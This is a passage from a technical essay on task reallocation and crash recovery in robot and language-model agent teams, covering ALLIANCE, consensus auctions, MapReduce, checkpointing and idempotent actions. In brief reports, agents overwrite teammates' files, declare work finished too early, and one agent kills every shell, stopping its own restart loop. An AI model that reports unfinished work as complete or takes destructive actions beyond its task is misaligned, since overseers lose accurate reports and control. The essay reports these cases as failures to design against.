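If the teammate crashes at minute 10, the watcher's motivation keeps rising at the slow rate until minute 15, when the silence limit passes and its motivation is 30. At the fast rate, its motivation takes another 3.5 minutes to reach 100, so the watcher takes over at minute 18.5.

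If the teammate gets stuck but keeps broadcasting, the slow rate applies throughout. The watcher's motivation reaches 100 at minute 50, and it takes over the task. The broadcasts delay the takeover by about half an hour but can't prevent it.

Both calculations assume that the watching robot is idle. The suppression term keeps a busy robot's motivation for other tasks at zero, so that motivation starts to rise only when the robot becomes free.

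| Teammate's failure | Takeover if the watcher is idle | Takeover if the watcher is busy until minute 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes at minute 10 | Minute 18.5 | Minute 35 |
| Gets stuck but keeps broadcasting | Minute 50 | Minute 53 |

The team now takes 25 minutes instead of 8.5 to replace the crashed robot, while the other case hardly changes. A team without spare agents should therefore divide its work into short tasks, so that every agent regularly has a chance to notice what needs doing.

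Parker developed an extension called L-ALLIANCE, in which robots learn these numbers from experience instead of having someone choose them. Each robot records how long it and its teammates took on their last few attempts at a task, and estimates each robot's time as the average plus one standard deviation. It then uses the estimate for itself both as its patience with teammates and as the time before it yields the task. The slow rate is the threshold divided by the patience, which in the example is 100 divided by 50, or 2. A robot that expects to need ten minutes will therefore wait ten minutes for a teammate, and a slower robot will wait longer.

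A robot uses the same records to choose its tasks. It first takes tasks that it expects to do better than any other robot and that no other robot is doing, starting with the longest. When none of these remain, it takes the shortest of the other tasks it can do.

Under this rule, language-model agents would wait a long time before taking over a stuck agent's task. If the median run takes 10 minutes and the log-standard deviation is 1.8, the spread that fits the coding data on response times, the average plus one standard deviation is about five hours. Only about 3% of healthy runs would last longer, but a stuck agent that kept broadcasting could hold its task for all that time. An estimate from a few recent runs would often miss the rare long ones and be much too short. The silence limit doesn't have this problem if the harness sends the broadcasts at regular intervals.

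### The waste-cleanup experiments

Parker tested ALLIANCE on three small wheeled robots called GREEN, BLUE and GOLD. They had to find two piles of objects that represented hazardous waste, carry the objects to a destination, and periodically return to the room's entrance to report progress. The robots had only approximate locations for the piles.

| What Parker did | What the robots did |
|---|---|
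| Nothing | GREEN searched while the others waited. GREEN then moved the left pile, BLUE moved the right pile and GOLD made the reports |
| Obstructed GREEN during the search | BLUE became impatient and searched instead, and GREEN gave up the task |
| Removed BLUE while it was moving the right pile | GOLD took over the right pile. GREEN and GOLD then interrupted their carrying to make the reports |
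| Removed GOLD, which was making the reports | GREEN and BLUE shared the reports between their trips |

No robot planned these changes. After BLUE was removed, GOLD took over its work, which left no robot making reports. The robots' motivation to report then rose until one of them took over that task.

BLUE also searched differently from GREEN, which followed the walls. BLUE's side sensors had failed during earlier runs, so it wandered in each direction for a fixed time. This second method needed fewer sensors, so a damaged robot could replace a healthy one.

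Parker presents each case as one typical run, with no success rates or average times, so the experiments show that the robots could reassign their work but not how reliably. Parker also logged more than 50 trials with a single pile and two or three robots, in which robots sometimes jammed against each other and she had to free them by hand. Occasionally, two robots mistook each other's gripper fingers for waste, grabbed them and lifted. The motivation formula has no term for robots getting in each other's way.

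### A guarantee that the team will finish

Parker proved that an ALLIANCE team will complete its mission unless a robot fails. The theorem requires three conditions:

- For every task, the team includes at least one robot designed to do it.
- Both rates of impatience are always above zero, and the threshold is finite.
- Robots make progress when working. Whenever a robot starts a task, it either continues long enough to reduce the remaining work by some minimum amount or suffers a failure. The remaining work never increases because of something the robots do.

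The proof has three steps:

1. An idle robot's motivation for some unfinished task keeps rising, so it eventually starts work.
2. Each attempt removes at least the minimum amount of work, whether the robot then finishes, carries on, yields or gives up.
3. The total work is finite, so a finite number of attempts completes it.

The theorem guarantees that if a robot fails, the only tasks that can remain unfinished are those it was designed to do and those that depend on them. This guarantees nothing for a team of identical language-model agents, since each agent can do every task. But the proof establishes a stronger result, that a task can remain unfinished only if every robot able to do it has failed, or if it depends on such a task.

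"Failed" here includes a robot that wrongly believes a task is complete. If all the agents in a team rely on one shared task list, a single false entry can make them all wrong at once. The theorem also sets no deadline for finishing the tasks.

Progress when working is the most demanding condition. Parker considered it generally reasonable but mentioned an exception, a robot that malfunctions and scatters waste the team has already moved. In a milder example she gave later, two clumsy janitor robots drop rubbish as they empty the bins, so if they clean the floor first, they have to clean it again. The designer can prevent this by specifying the order, but ALLIANCE has no way to protect finished work from later tasks.

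The janitors still finish, because the bins contain only so much rubbish. The condition is therefore stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the job starts with $z$ units of work, each attempt removes at least $\varepsilon$, and the robots' mistakes add at most $D$ units in total. The number of attempts is then at most

$$\frac{z + D}{\varepsilon}$$

If a team has 100 units of work and each attempt removes 5, it needs at most 20 attempts. If mistakes add 50 units in total, it needs at most 30. The team is guaranteed to finish unless mistakes can keep adding work without limit, as when two programmers keep rewriting the same function to suit different designs.

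Language-model agents can also break the other part of the condition, that every attempt must leave less to do. An agent that spends its whole attempt reading and loses the task before saving anything leaves just as much to do, and its successor may repeat this. A team must therefore wait long enough before reassigning a task for the agent to save something useful.

### Reaching agreement through bids

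ALLIANCE ensures that a robot does each task, but it doesn't look for the best allocation. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) shows how agents can hold an auction without an auctioneer. Its consensus-based bundle algorithm repeats two phases until nothing changes.

In the bidding phase, each agent builds an ordered list of tasks, called its bundle. It looks for the task that would add most to its total score. If that gain is higher than any bid it knows of for the task, the agent adds the task to its bundle and bids the gain. It repeats this until its bundle is full or it can't outbid anyone.

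In the conflict-resolution phase, agents tell their neighbours the highest bid they know of for each task and who made it. They also exchange timestamps to discard old information. If an agent has been outbid on a task, it drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would also do the lost task.

Suppose three agents can each take two tasks. The table shows what each task is worth to an agent that does nothing else. A second task is worth 3 points less than the table shows, because of the extra reading.

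| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 8 |

A bids 10 for task 1 and then 6 for task 2. B bids 12 for task 1 and 4 for task 3. C bids 8 for task 3 and 2 for task 2. When they compare bids, B wins task 1 and C wins task 3. A has the highest bid for task 2, but it lost task 1, so it drops both. In the next round, A bids the full 9 for task 2, and neither B nor C can beat that. The total is 29, which happens to be the best possible.

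If the agents update in step and their scores are accurate, the algorithm achieves at least half of the best possible total score, because it produces the same allocation as a greedy method that uses every agent's scores and has that guarantee. The number of rounds is at most the number of tasks multiplied by the number of links between the two most distant agents. Twenty tasks would take at most 20 rounds if every agent could reach every other directly, and at most 80 if five agents formed a chain.

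Agents can agree on who does what without agreeing about the state of the world. If one estimates that a task is close and another that it is far away, their bids may produce a poor allocation, but they will still agree on it. Choi and colleagues consider this a main advantage of the method, because agreeing on a list of bids takes much less communication than agreeing on everything each agent has seen.

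The guarantees also require diminishing marginal gain, meaning that a task never becomes more valuable to an agent because of other tasks in its bundle. This condition often holds for robots with limited time or fuel, but it probably fails for many language-model agents. Once an agent has read a module to fix one bug, fixing a second bug there takes less work, so the second task is worth more than it would be alone. Two agents might then each outbid the other on the task that the other's remaining bids depended on. Both would drop their bundles, and this could happen repeatedly. An agent can restore the condition by never bidding more for a later task than for an earlier one, but it will then understate how well it could do related tasks together. Another option is to group bugs from the same module into one task before bidding starts.

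Agents must also bid honestly and on a common scale. Evidence on how language models forecast their own success suggests that a program should calculate the bid scores.

Now suppose B crashes. Task 1 should go to A, which would gain 7 points from it as a second task, while C would gain only 1. But both survivors' lists still show B's winning bid of 12, which neither can beat. A crashed agent therefore keeps its tasks until the others decide it has failed and delete its bids. All of them have to do this, because an agent that hasn't may pass the old bids back to one that has. Bidding then resumes, A takes task 1, and the total is 24.

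The survivors can keep their existing bundles and bid only for the abandoned tasks, which disrupts the least work. Restarting the auction may give a better allocation, but it takes more rounds and may move tasks that agents have already begun. In both cases, the bundle algorithm replaces the coordinator in assigning tasks, but the agents still need a way to detect failures. If the network splits in two and each half declares the other dead, each will take over the other's tasks and duplicate its work.

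The basic algorithm treats tasks as independent. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions* (Whitten, Choi and colleagues) extends it to tasks whose value depends on whether another task has been taken, or on when that task happens. An agent can bid on a dependent task optimistically, before anyone has taken the other task, or pessimistically, only after someone has. Software projects contain many dependent tasks. For example, writing tests for a component is of little use if nobody will build it.

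Methods also differ on whether a busy agent should abandon its task for a failed teammate's. A busy robot in ALLIANCE never does so directly, and one in the bundle algorithm adds the new task to its queue. *CARE* (Song and Gupta, 2019) lets the failed robot's neighbours decide immediately. Its robots search an area for targets such as mines. When one fails, its neighbours compare how many targets probably remain in each region, how far they would have to travel, and whether their batteries would last. One of them may then move from a region with few remaining targets to the failed robot's more valuable one. In simulation, the teams covered the whole area despite failures. But the design assumes perfect communication between every pair of robots, so it does not cover the case of a silent robot that may still be working.

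### Language-model agents that choose their own tasks

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents that allocated their own work. Each team had one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2), and had to write twenty short Python functions, each in its own file.

In the preassigned teams, a program divided the functions among the agents before they began. In the self-claiming teams, the agents saw a shared task list each round and chose their own tasks. The researchers used three subjects: a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data and a program for drawing graphics. For each subject, they varied how many functions depended on earlier ones and ran every combination five times.

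Dependencies limit how much a team can gain. If a fraction $p$ of the work can proceed in parallel, Amdahl's law, a standard result from computing, gives the greatest possible speedup for $n$ agents:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

The speedup limit for five agents was 3.6 in the most parallel version of the tasks, 1.7 in the mixed version and 1.2 in the most serial one, so a modest average speedup is to be expected.

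| Measure | Preassigned | Self-claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Median speedup compared with one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Median number of failed tests during a run | 4 | 19 |
| Median straggler gap | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |
| Repeat runs after a team ran out of rounds | 0 | 91 |

A speedup of 0.88 means that the typical self-claiming team took about 14% longer than a single agent. These teams also sent more messages and had more rounds in which an agent used tokens without finishing anything. Mieczkowski and colleagues compared the multiple by which each team's token use increased with the team's speedup. The two differed by only 0.02 in the median preassigned run, but the token multiple exceeded the speedup by 1.17 in the median self-claiming run.

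The true difference in speed is probably larger, because leaving out failed attempts makes self-claiming look better than it was. When a team ran out of rounds, the researchers repeated the run up to twice and excluded it if it never finished. Only self-claiming teams ran out of rounds, and GPT-5.2 accounted for 60 of the 91 repeats.

The agents in self-claiming teams interfered with each other in three ways: two agents edited the same file in the same round, one overwrote a file that a teammate had written earlier, or one started a function before the functions it needed existed. In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the first task at the same time, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to round to three.

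Parker's condition of progress when working seems to fail here, because agents undid work that their teammates had finished. How much damage they did is less clear. Replacing a good file with an equally good one wastes effort but doesn't add to the remaining work. The count of failed tests is also an imperfect measure of the damage, since agents ran all the tests each time, presumably including those for functions nobody had written yet.

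The damage was usually limited. The design implies 675 self-claiming runs, so even if every repeat followed a different failed run, at least 86% of the runs finished on the first attempt. This matches the case of the clumsy janitors, where mistakes add a finite amount of work and the team eventually finishes. But a run counted as finished when the agents had marked all twenty tasks as complete, and nobody checked whether the final code passed its tests.

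Self-claiming teams did better than preassigned teams only on the straggler gap, which is how much longer the slowest agent took in each round than its teammates did on average. Mieczkowski and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to flexible assignment, because a fast agent can pick up work that would otherwise wait for a slow one. ALLIANCE reassigns tasks for the same reason. But uneven workloads may explain part of the difference. The program that preassigned tasks gave each chain of dependent functions to a single agent, and among preassigned teams the gap was 3.91 seconds in the mixed version but only 1.73 seconds in the parallel one. Self-claiming also reduced the gap by only about a second per round, which didn't make the teams faster overall.

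The experiment provides little evidence about dropout, since the researchers removed no agents and left fault tolerance to future work. But it produced at least one case that impatience might have resolved. In a team of four Claude agents, an agent called Dev3 sent the same message for 13 rounds in a row. It had written the code for tasks 6 to 16 but was still blocked on task 5, which it listed as belonging to Dev3, so if the log is correct, it was waiting for itself. The study describes no time limit on claims, so nothing forced Dev3 to give up task 5. An ALLIANCE robot would eventually have dropped the task, or an idle teammate would have become impatient and done it.

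The experiment also does not compare self-claiming with a language-model coordinator. The program that assigned the tasks knew every dependency in advance. In a real project, a coordinator has to discover the dependencies and can get them wrong.

### Preventing conflicts over shared files

The self-claiming teams already had two protections against conflicts. A program stopped agents from claiming a task until the tasks before it were complete, and a file lock stopped them from editing a file while another agent held it. Teammates' work still disappeared, probably because the lock covered only the moment of writing.

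Suppose agents A and B both read version 1 of a file. A repairs one function and saves version 2. B repairs a different function in its copy of version 1 and saves that as version 3, which overwrites A's repair. The lock doesn't prevent this because the two agents never write at the same time. Language-model agents are especially prone to this problem because they may take minutes to reply, and the information in their context windows can go out of date in the meantime. In Mieczkowski's experiment, all the agents in a round worked from the same list and replied at the same time, so three agents could see that a task was free and all start on it.

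| Protection | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lock during writing | Two edits mixing in one file | An agent saves changes to an outdated copy |
| Lock from reading to writing | Changes to outdated copies | A crashed agent blocks the file until the lock expires |
| Version check before saving | Changes to outdated copies, without making anyone wait | Agents must redo edits to a busy file, and can still replace good work |
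| Tests before accepting a change | Changes that break tested behaviour | Changes do damage that no test covers |

With a version check, the repository would reject B's change because the file was already at version 2. B would then have to read the new version and redo its repair. This suits agents that may crash, since no agent has to wait for a lock held by a crashed one. But it wouldn't stop an agent from reading a teammate's latest version and replacing it with something worse. To prevent that, the repository has to test each change before accepting it.

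Such a test can restore part of Parker's condition. If the repository accepts a change only when every previously passing test still passes, the number of passing tests can't fall, so agents can't add to the remaining work, as measured by the tests. A proof project comes even closer to meeting the condition, because a lemma the checker has accepted stays proved unless somebody changes its statement or the definitions it uses. For the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a shared database and grading program protected both claims on tasks and finished work. These agents also had a lead agent, so their success doesn't show how well claims work without a coordinator.

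Claiming a task must be one indivisible operation that checks whether the task is free and records its new owner. If three agents then claim the same task, one gets it and the other two are refused. Agents should wait for the answer before writing any code. An ordinary database can handle claims reliably, but if it fails, no agent can claim a task. ALLIANCE was designed to work without this kind of central store.

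Parker suggested that combining negotiation with impatience might offer the benefits of both. In a language-model team, the database could assign free tasks, while ALLIANCE's limits determine when an owner loses one. With the settings from the worked example, a claim would lapse after 5 minutes without a signal from the harness, or after 50 minutes without a new passing test. If the database also numbered successive claims on a task, as it can number successive coordinators, the repository could reject any change made under an old claim. A slow agent that lost its task might keep working, but it couldn't overwrite its successor's files.

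## Handing over half-finished work

An agent that takes over a task from a failed teammate needs a description of the task and a record of what the teammate did and learned. It also needs to know what effects the teammate's work has already had, such as half-edited files, a running server or a sent email.

In the box-pushing trials, a robot could take over from a lost pusher with almost none of this information, because the team needed no record of progress beyond the box's position.

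A language-model agent often leaves a much less complete record. Suppose an agent spends an hour finding out why a shop's website shows old prices. It rules out the database and the time-zone settings, then discovers that a temporary store of prices never expires. It has changed two of the three files that need fixing when its process dies. The two changed files survive, but the reasoning was in the context window and is lost. The successor can't see what the first agent ruled out or that a third file needs changing. It may repeat the investigation, or undo the edits because the partial fix has broken the website.

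### Tasks that any agent can repeat

Tasks are easiest to hand over when a successor can safely repeat them. Dwork, Halpern and Waarts studied such tasks in *Performing work efficiently in the presence of faults*, and presented a first version in 1992. In their problem, which became known as Do-All, $t$ processes communicate only by messages and must complete $n$ independent units of work, even if all but one crash.

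The units must be idempotent, which means that doing one twice has the same effect as doing it once. A process may finish a unit and crash before reporting it, and the others must then repeat it. Closing a valve and checking a step in a formal proof are both idempotent.

There are two obvious solutions. In the first, every process does every unit, which requires no messages but up to $tn$ units of work. In the second, one process works at a time and reports each finished unit to all the others. The team then does at most $n + t - 1$ units, and no method can guarantee fewer, but it sends almost $tn$ messages.

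Dwork and colleagues' first protocol reports often to a few processes and rarely to all of them. With 16 processes and 1,600 units, it works like this:

1. The processes form four groups of four, and process 0 starts working alone.
2. After every 100 units, it reports to the rest of its own group.
3. After every 400 units, it also reports to the other groups, one at a time. It tells its own group each time it has informed another, so that a successor can continue the announcements.
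4. If process 0 crashes, process 1 continues from the last report it received. If process 1 crashes, process 2 takes over, and so on.

A successor from the same group repeats at most 100 units, which adds at most 1,600 units across 16 processes. When a new group takes over, it repeats at most 400 units, which also adds at most 1,600 across four groups. Together with the original 1,600 units, the total is at most 4,800, or $3n$. A similar count gives at most $9t\sqrt{t}$ messages.

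| Method | Most units of work | Most messages |
|---|---|---|
| Every process does everything | 25,600 | 0 |
| One process works and reports every unit to all | 1,615 | About 24,000 |
| One process works and reports at two levels | 4,800 | 576 |

This protocol keeps all but one process idle, so it is slow even when nothing fails. Another protocol in the same paper divides the work among the processes. In this example, it would take 102 rounds and 512 messages if no process crashed, and more messages as the number of crashes rose.

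Fischer and Gelles (2026), in *The Task Completion Problem and its Application to Crash-Resilient Computation*, found a faster parallel method for when a large share of the team crashes. With $n$ tasks and $n$ machines, the number of rounds is proportional to $\log n$, so doubling both adds a fixed number of rounds. The main obstacle is that a machine can crash while announcing its results, which leaves the survivors with different lists of unfinished tasks. The method assigns each task to a set of machines in advance, with the sets chosen so that most machines get a similar number of unfinished tasks, whichever tasks remain. A machine with an outdated list just repeats some finished work.

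The method also requires tasks to be "executor-safe", meaning that an agent that attempts a task will complete it unless the agent crashes. Language-model agents don't meet this condition, because they can work to the end of a task and still get it wrong. Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that traditional models of distributed systems often assume well-defined failures, while language models' failures can be "semantic and probabilistic". The Do-All bounds therefore limit how much work crashes can waste, but they don't guarantee that a language-model team will finish.

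Most language-model teams have a shared repository or database, which these processes lack. Dwork and colleagues note that the problem becomes much simpler when processes can record finished work in shared memory. A team with reliable shared storage doesn't need their protocol, but it still has to decide how often to save.

### Re-running lost tasks in MapReduce

Google began building MapReduce in 2003 to process large amounts of data on thousands of cheap machines, some of which would be failing at any given time. In a MapReduce job, each map task processes one piece of the input, for instance by counting the words in some web pages, and reduce tasks then combine the results. A central program, the master, assigns the tasks and regularly contacts each worker. If a worker goes too long without responding, the master gives its unfinished tasks to other workers.

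When a worker fails, the master also re-runs the map tasks that worker had finished, because their results were stored on its own disk and can no longer be reached. Finished reduce tasks do not need re-running, because their results are in a shared file system. Similarly, a language-model agent's findings are lost if it fails while they exist only in its context window, but they survive if it has already saved them to a shared file.

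Google tested recovery by sorting about a terabyte of data on roughly 1,700 machines. A normal run took 891 seconds. When the engineers killed 200 of 1,746 worker processes several minutes into a run, the job took 933 seconds, 5% longer. The machines kept running, and another program immediately started new workers on them. The test therefore measured the delay from losing work in progress more than the delay from losing machines, so it is closer to a failure in a language-model team than to one in a robot team.

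Slow workers caused a longer delay. Near the end of a job, the master normally starts a backup copy of each unfinished task and uses whichever copy finishes first. Without backups, the sort took 1,283 seconds, or 44% longer. All but five tasks had finished by 960 seconds, and those five took another 300 seconds or so. Backups usually add no more than a few percent to a job's computing. They work well when a faulty disk or an overloaded machine causes the delay, because the second copy runs on another machine. A second language-model agent might likewise avoid the first agent's unproductive approach, but it would face the same difficulty if the task itself is hard.

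MapReduce also prevents half-finished output from reaching other workers. Each task writes to a temporary file, and the system gives the file its final name only when the task is complete. If two copies of a reduce task finish, the final file still contains the output of only one. Coding agents can get similar protection by working in private copies of the repository and merging only finished changes.

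Re-running a task is simplest when it produces the same output each time, but language-model agents' output usually varies. Suppose one agent writes a function that returns a delay in minutes, and a teammate starts writing code that uses it. The first agent crashes before merging its work, and its successor writes a function that returns seconds. Both versions may be correct, but the teammate's code works only with the first. MapReduce has the same weakness with tasks whose output varies. A team can reduce the risk by specifying each function's inputs and outputs before the work starts, or by letting agents use only merged code.

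Some tasks crash every worker that attempts them. A MapReduce worker that hits a fatal error can send a last message identifying the record it was processing. If the same record causes more than one failure, the master tells the next worker to skip it. A language-model coordinator could count failures the same way and ask a person to look at the task after two or three.

### Checkpoints and logs

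A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state of some work, from which a successor can continue. Saving too rarely wastes work after a crash, while saving too often wastes time when nothing goes wrong. Let $C$ be the time it takes to save, $T$ the working time between saves, $m$ the mean time between crashes, and $R$ the time a successor needs to understand the saved state. A crash happens on average halfway between two saves, so the time lost per unit of work is approximately

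$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{T/2 + R}{m}$$

which is smallest when

$$T = \sqrt{2Cm}$$

If saving takes one minute and an agent crashes once every eight hours on average, it should save its work about every 31 minutes. Saving and redoing lost work then take up about 6.5% of working time. If the successor needs 20 minutes to read the notes and code, that adds another 4%.

Detailed notes take longer to write but make $R$ smaller, and they are most valuable when handovers are frequent. Suppose an agent spends two minutes on each save, which cuts its successor's reading time from 20 minutes to 5. With a crash every eight hours, the total loss falls only from 10.6% to 10.2%. With a crash every two hours, it falls from about 30% to 22%.

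A log records each action since the last checkpoint. A conventional program can often recover its exact state by processing the logged inputs again. A language model may respond differently the second time, so the harness has to restore the original replies and tool results from the log instead of generating new ones. Some coding tools can do this. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, can resume an earlier conversation.

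Resuming the full conversation makes sense after a crash unrelated to the agent's reasoning. If the agent was stuck in a loop, the conversation contains whatever misled it, and a fresh agent with a short summary may do better. In the simulated rescue mission described earlier, a language-model coordinator saved more people when it worked from a current summary than from its full decision history. That coordinator wasn't replacing a failed one, so the result supports short handover notes only indirectly.

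### Actions that are unsafe to repeat

A log can show that an agent was about to take an action without showing whether it succeeded. The successor's next step should depend on whether it can safely repeat that action.

| Action | Effect of doing it twice | What the successor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | None | Read it again, since it may have changed |
| Run tests | Usually just extra time, unless the tests change shared data | Run them again on a clean copy |
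| Change a time limit in a file to 60 seconds | None, unless a teammate has changed it since | Check the current value first |
| Double a time limit in a file | 30 seconds becomes 60, then 120 | Compare the file with its earlier version |
| Send an email | The recipient gets two copies | Look in the sent folder |
| Pay an invoice | The money leaves the account twice | Repeat the request with its original key |

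The two edits to the time limit show that a task's wording can determine whether the task is idempotent. Where possible, a coordinator should specify the result it wants instead of the change to make.

A payment can't be made safe by rewording it, but a unique request key can prevent a second payment:

1. The coordinator creates a key, such as "pay-invoice-4711", and saves it with the task before any agent starts.
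2. The agent sends the payment request together with the key.
3. The payment service records the key and makes the payment as one indivisible operation.
4. The agent crashes before it can save the receipt.
5. The successor sends the same request with the same key. The service recognises the key and returns the original receipt without paying again.

This works only if both agents use the same key, so the harness should attach it automatically. If each agent generates its own, the service will treat the second request as a new payment. Even a shared key won't help if the successor pays the invoice in two instalments, because those are different requests.

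Ordinary email has no such check. If an agent records an email as sent before sending it and crashes in between, the email never goes out. If it sends the email first and crashes before recording that, its successor may send a second copy. Checking the sent folder usually shows whether the email went out, but without a reliable record the team has to decide whether a missing email or a duplicate would be worse. For a reminder, a duplicate is probably better than nothing. An agent that can't find out whether an important payment went through should ask a person.

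### How current teams save their state

Language-model teams need handovers even when no agent crashes, because a long job can exceed an agent's context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) described making steady progress across many context windows as an open problem. According to ZenML's case-study entry on this work, agents that lost their memory between sessions left features incomplete, repeated work or declared the project finished too early.

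Anthropic's solution was to have a first agent set up a list of features, a progress file and a git repository, which keeps every saved version of the project's files. A coding agent then made some progress in each session and left the code in working order. These records cover most of what a successor needs. The feature list describes the task, git shows what earlier sessions changed, and the progress file can record what they learned. Anthropic later used structured documents to pass context between sessions in a team of three agents that planned, wrote and evaluated applications.

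Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that saves its plan to external memory before it delegates any searches. This keeps the plan from being lost when the context window exceeds 200,000 tokens and the system cuts off text. The saved plan would also help a replacement for a crashed lead, but the lead would have to save later search results too.

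The most detailed account of a team built around handovers comes from Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. In early 2026, sixteen agents using Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. They needed nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. Each session began in a fresh container with no context, so the agents had to pass on everything through files:

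- An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git made the second choose another.
- Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged its teammates' changes, uploaded the result and removed its claim.
- Carlini told the agents to keep extensive documentation and progress files up to date. When stuck on a bug, they often kept a list of failed approaches and remaining tasks.

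The list of failed approaches is especially useful, because finished code seldom shows what its author tried and abandoned. But Carlini describes no time limit on claims. If an agent crashed, its claim would presumably remain until another agent or a person noticed and removed it. Any work it hadn't uploaded might be lost with its container. Uploading partial work to a branch separate from the main version would preserve it without giving teammates broken code.

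In one case, an agent accidentally ran a command that killed every copy of the shell, the program that executes typed commands. This stopped both the agent and the loop that was supposed to start the next session. A restart program should therefore run somewhere the agent can't stop it. The harness should also log each command before running it, so that a successor can see the last command.

Carlini says that new agents spent significant time orienting themselves, especially on large projects, but doesn't report how much. It can't be worked out from the project's total of 2 billion input tokens, because that total also includes all the other reading. An experiment on handover would need to interrupt agents at the same point in a task and compare successors given different records.

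Clearing an agent's context can also help. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, and added context resets to the harness to prevent this. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses these resets to show how the assumptions behind a harness can become outdated as models improve. Teams should therefore check periodically whether a new model still needs the handovers designed for an old one.

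A system can also avoid a handover by having the agent repair its work while it still has its context. EAGER, by Zhang and colleagues, does this by prompting the agent to reconsider. If the fault seems to involve the whole team, it prompts a review of how the agents are coordinating. The gains in accuracy were small, and this approach can't help an agent that has crashed.

### When a replacement is easy to start

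When a robot breaks down, the remaining robots have to do its work until someone repairs or replaces it, so the coordinator must decide which of their other tasks to delay. The harness can usually replace a crashed language-model agent by starting another copy on the same task, so the other agents don't have to change tasks. The team temporarily loses the crashed agent's working time and permanently loses any context that the agent didn't save.

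Carlini's project cost just under \$20,000 for 2,000 sessions, or about \$10 per session. If 100 of those sessions had crashed halfway through without saving anything, repeating the lost work would have cost about \$500, or 2.5% of the total. Each replacement would have had to orient itself, but so did every other session in the project. A crash is therefore only slightly worse than an ordinary change of task in a team that starts a new session for every task.

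Losing an agent with a long history can do much more damage. The lead agent in Martin's Fermat project coordinated 999 helpers for more than a day. A replacement could read the shared database and the finished proofs, but these might not show why the lead divided the work as it did or which plans it rejected. Saving decisions and reasons is therefore more important for a coordinator than for a worker that proves one lemma.

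Shorter tasks limit how much work a crash can destroy. Google often divided a MapReduce job into 200,000 map tasks for 2,000 machines, so a failed worker's tasks could be spread across the rest. Language-model agents can't divide work as finely because they have to read before they can start. If the reading takes 10 minutes, an agent that then works for 20 minutes spends a third of its time on it. With two hours of work per task, that share falls to 8%, but a crash can destroy up to two hours of unsaved work. Regular checkpoints let a team use longer tasks without taking that risk.

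Language-model agents also become scarce when the team reaches a spending limit or the model service restricts calls. In Anthropic's 2025 data, multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, so restarting a whole team can be expensive. If the team can't add another agent, the coordinator again has to choose which surviving agent takes over, taking into account reload times like those in the four-agent example.

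## Assigning spare agents before anything fails

Reassigning a task takes time, and the coordinator has to notice the failure first. A team can also prepare for losses before the work starts by keeping some agents idle as spares, giving one task to several agents at once, or dividing the work so that even the worst loss does limited damage.

### Spares and duplicates

Suppose a job has 20 tasks, and each agent has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. If two agents work on every task, the team needs 40 agents and has an 82% chance of finishing all the tasks. If 20 agents work and five wait as spares, the team needs 25 agents and has a 97% chance that at least 20 survive. The five spares do better than 20 duplicates because a spare can replace any agent that fails, while a duplicate protects only its own task.

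The 97% figure applies when the coordinator notices every failure, any spare can do any task, and enough time remains to start again. Duplicates don't need these conditions, because the second agent is already working when the first one stops, so they suit tasks with tight deadlines and failures that are hard to detect. DRAMA's ordered backups fall between spares and duplicates, since each backup has its own work but is assigned in advance to take over a particular agent's task.

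A spare can also do useful work while it waits, as the debris-clearing robots did in the disaster-relief simulations described earlier. If there is no useful work near a place that might need a robot, the method of Rossano and colleagues can send one there to wait by adding a task that has no value of its own.

A spare robot costs money to buy and transport even if it stays idle, but a team that can start new language-model agents on demand pays nothing for a spare until it starts one. The team could also start a spare early and have it read the relevant files, which would shorten the handover but use tokens even if nothing failed.

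### The arithmetic of independence

If three agents attempt the same task and each fails 20% of the time, the chance that all three fail is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, provided their failures are independent.

Now suppose that a common cause, such as an outage, stops every agent 5% of the time, and that each agent still fails 20% of the time overall. In the other 95% of cases, each agent must fail about 15.8% of the time to make up the total. If $p$ is the overall failure rate and $c$ the chance of the common cause, the chance that all $n$ agents fail is

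$$c + (1-c)\left(\frac{p-c}{1-c}\right)^n$$

| Agents on the task | All fail, independent failures | All fail, 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

With three agents, the common cause makes total failure almost seven times as likely, and adding more agents can never bring its probability below 5%. Testing the agents one at a time won't reveal this, because each agent fails 20% of the time in both columns.

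Using different kinds of agent can reduce the effect of a common cause of failure. Notomista, Mayya and colleagues (2021), in *A Resilient and Energy-Aware Task Allocation Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, give the example of a team that has to carry objects to several places. Strong winds stop the flying robots and would stop any spare ones too, so ground robots take over. Their framework lists each robot's parts separately from the abilities those parts provide, so the allocator can find another set of parts that provides the same ability.

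### Choosing a team that can lose members

When a team doesn't have enough agents to duplicate every task, it can choose its members or their positions so that the survivors still do well after the worst possible loss. *Resilient Monotone Submodular Maximization* (Tzoumas, Gatsis and colleagues, 2017) gives a fast method for this when extra members have diminishing returns.

Diminishing returns means that a new member adds less value to a larger group than to a smaller one it contains. Cameras are a typical case, because a new camera may see targets that the others already cover. If $f(A)$ is the value of group $A$, and $A$ is part of a larger group $B$, then for any new member $x$

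$$f(A \cup \{x\}) - f(A) \ge f(B \cup \{x\}) - f(B)$$

The problem is to choose $n$ members so that the group keeps as much value as possible after losing whichever $k$ members would hurt it most. The method has two steps:

1. Choose the $k$ members that are most valuable on their own. These act as bait.
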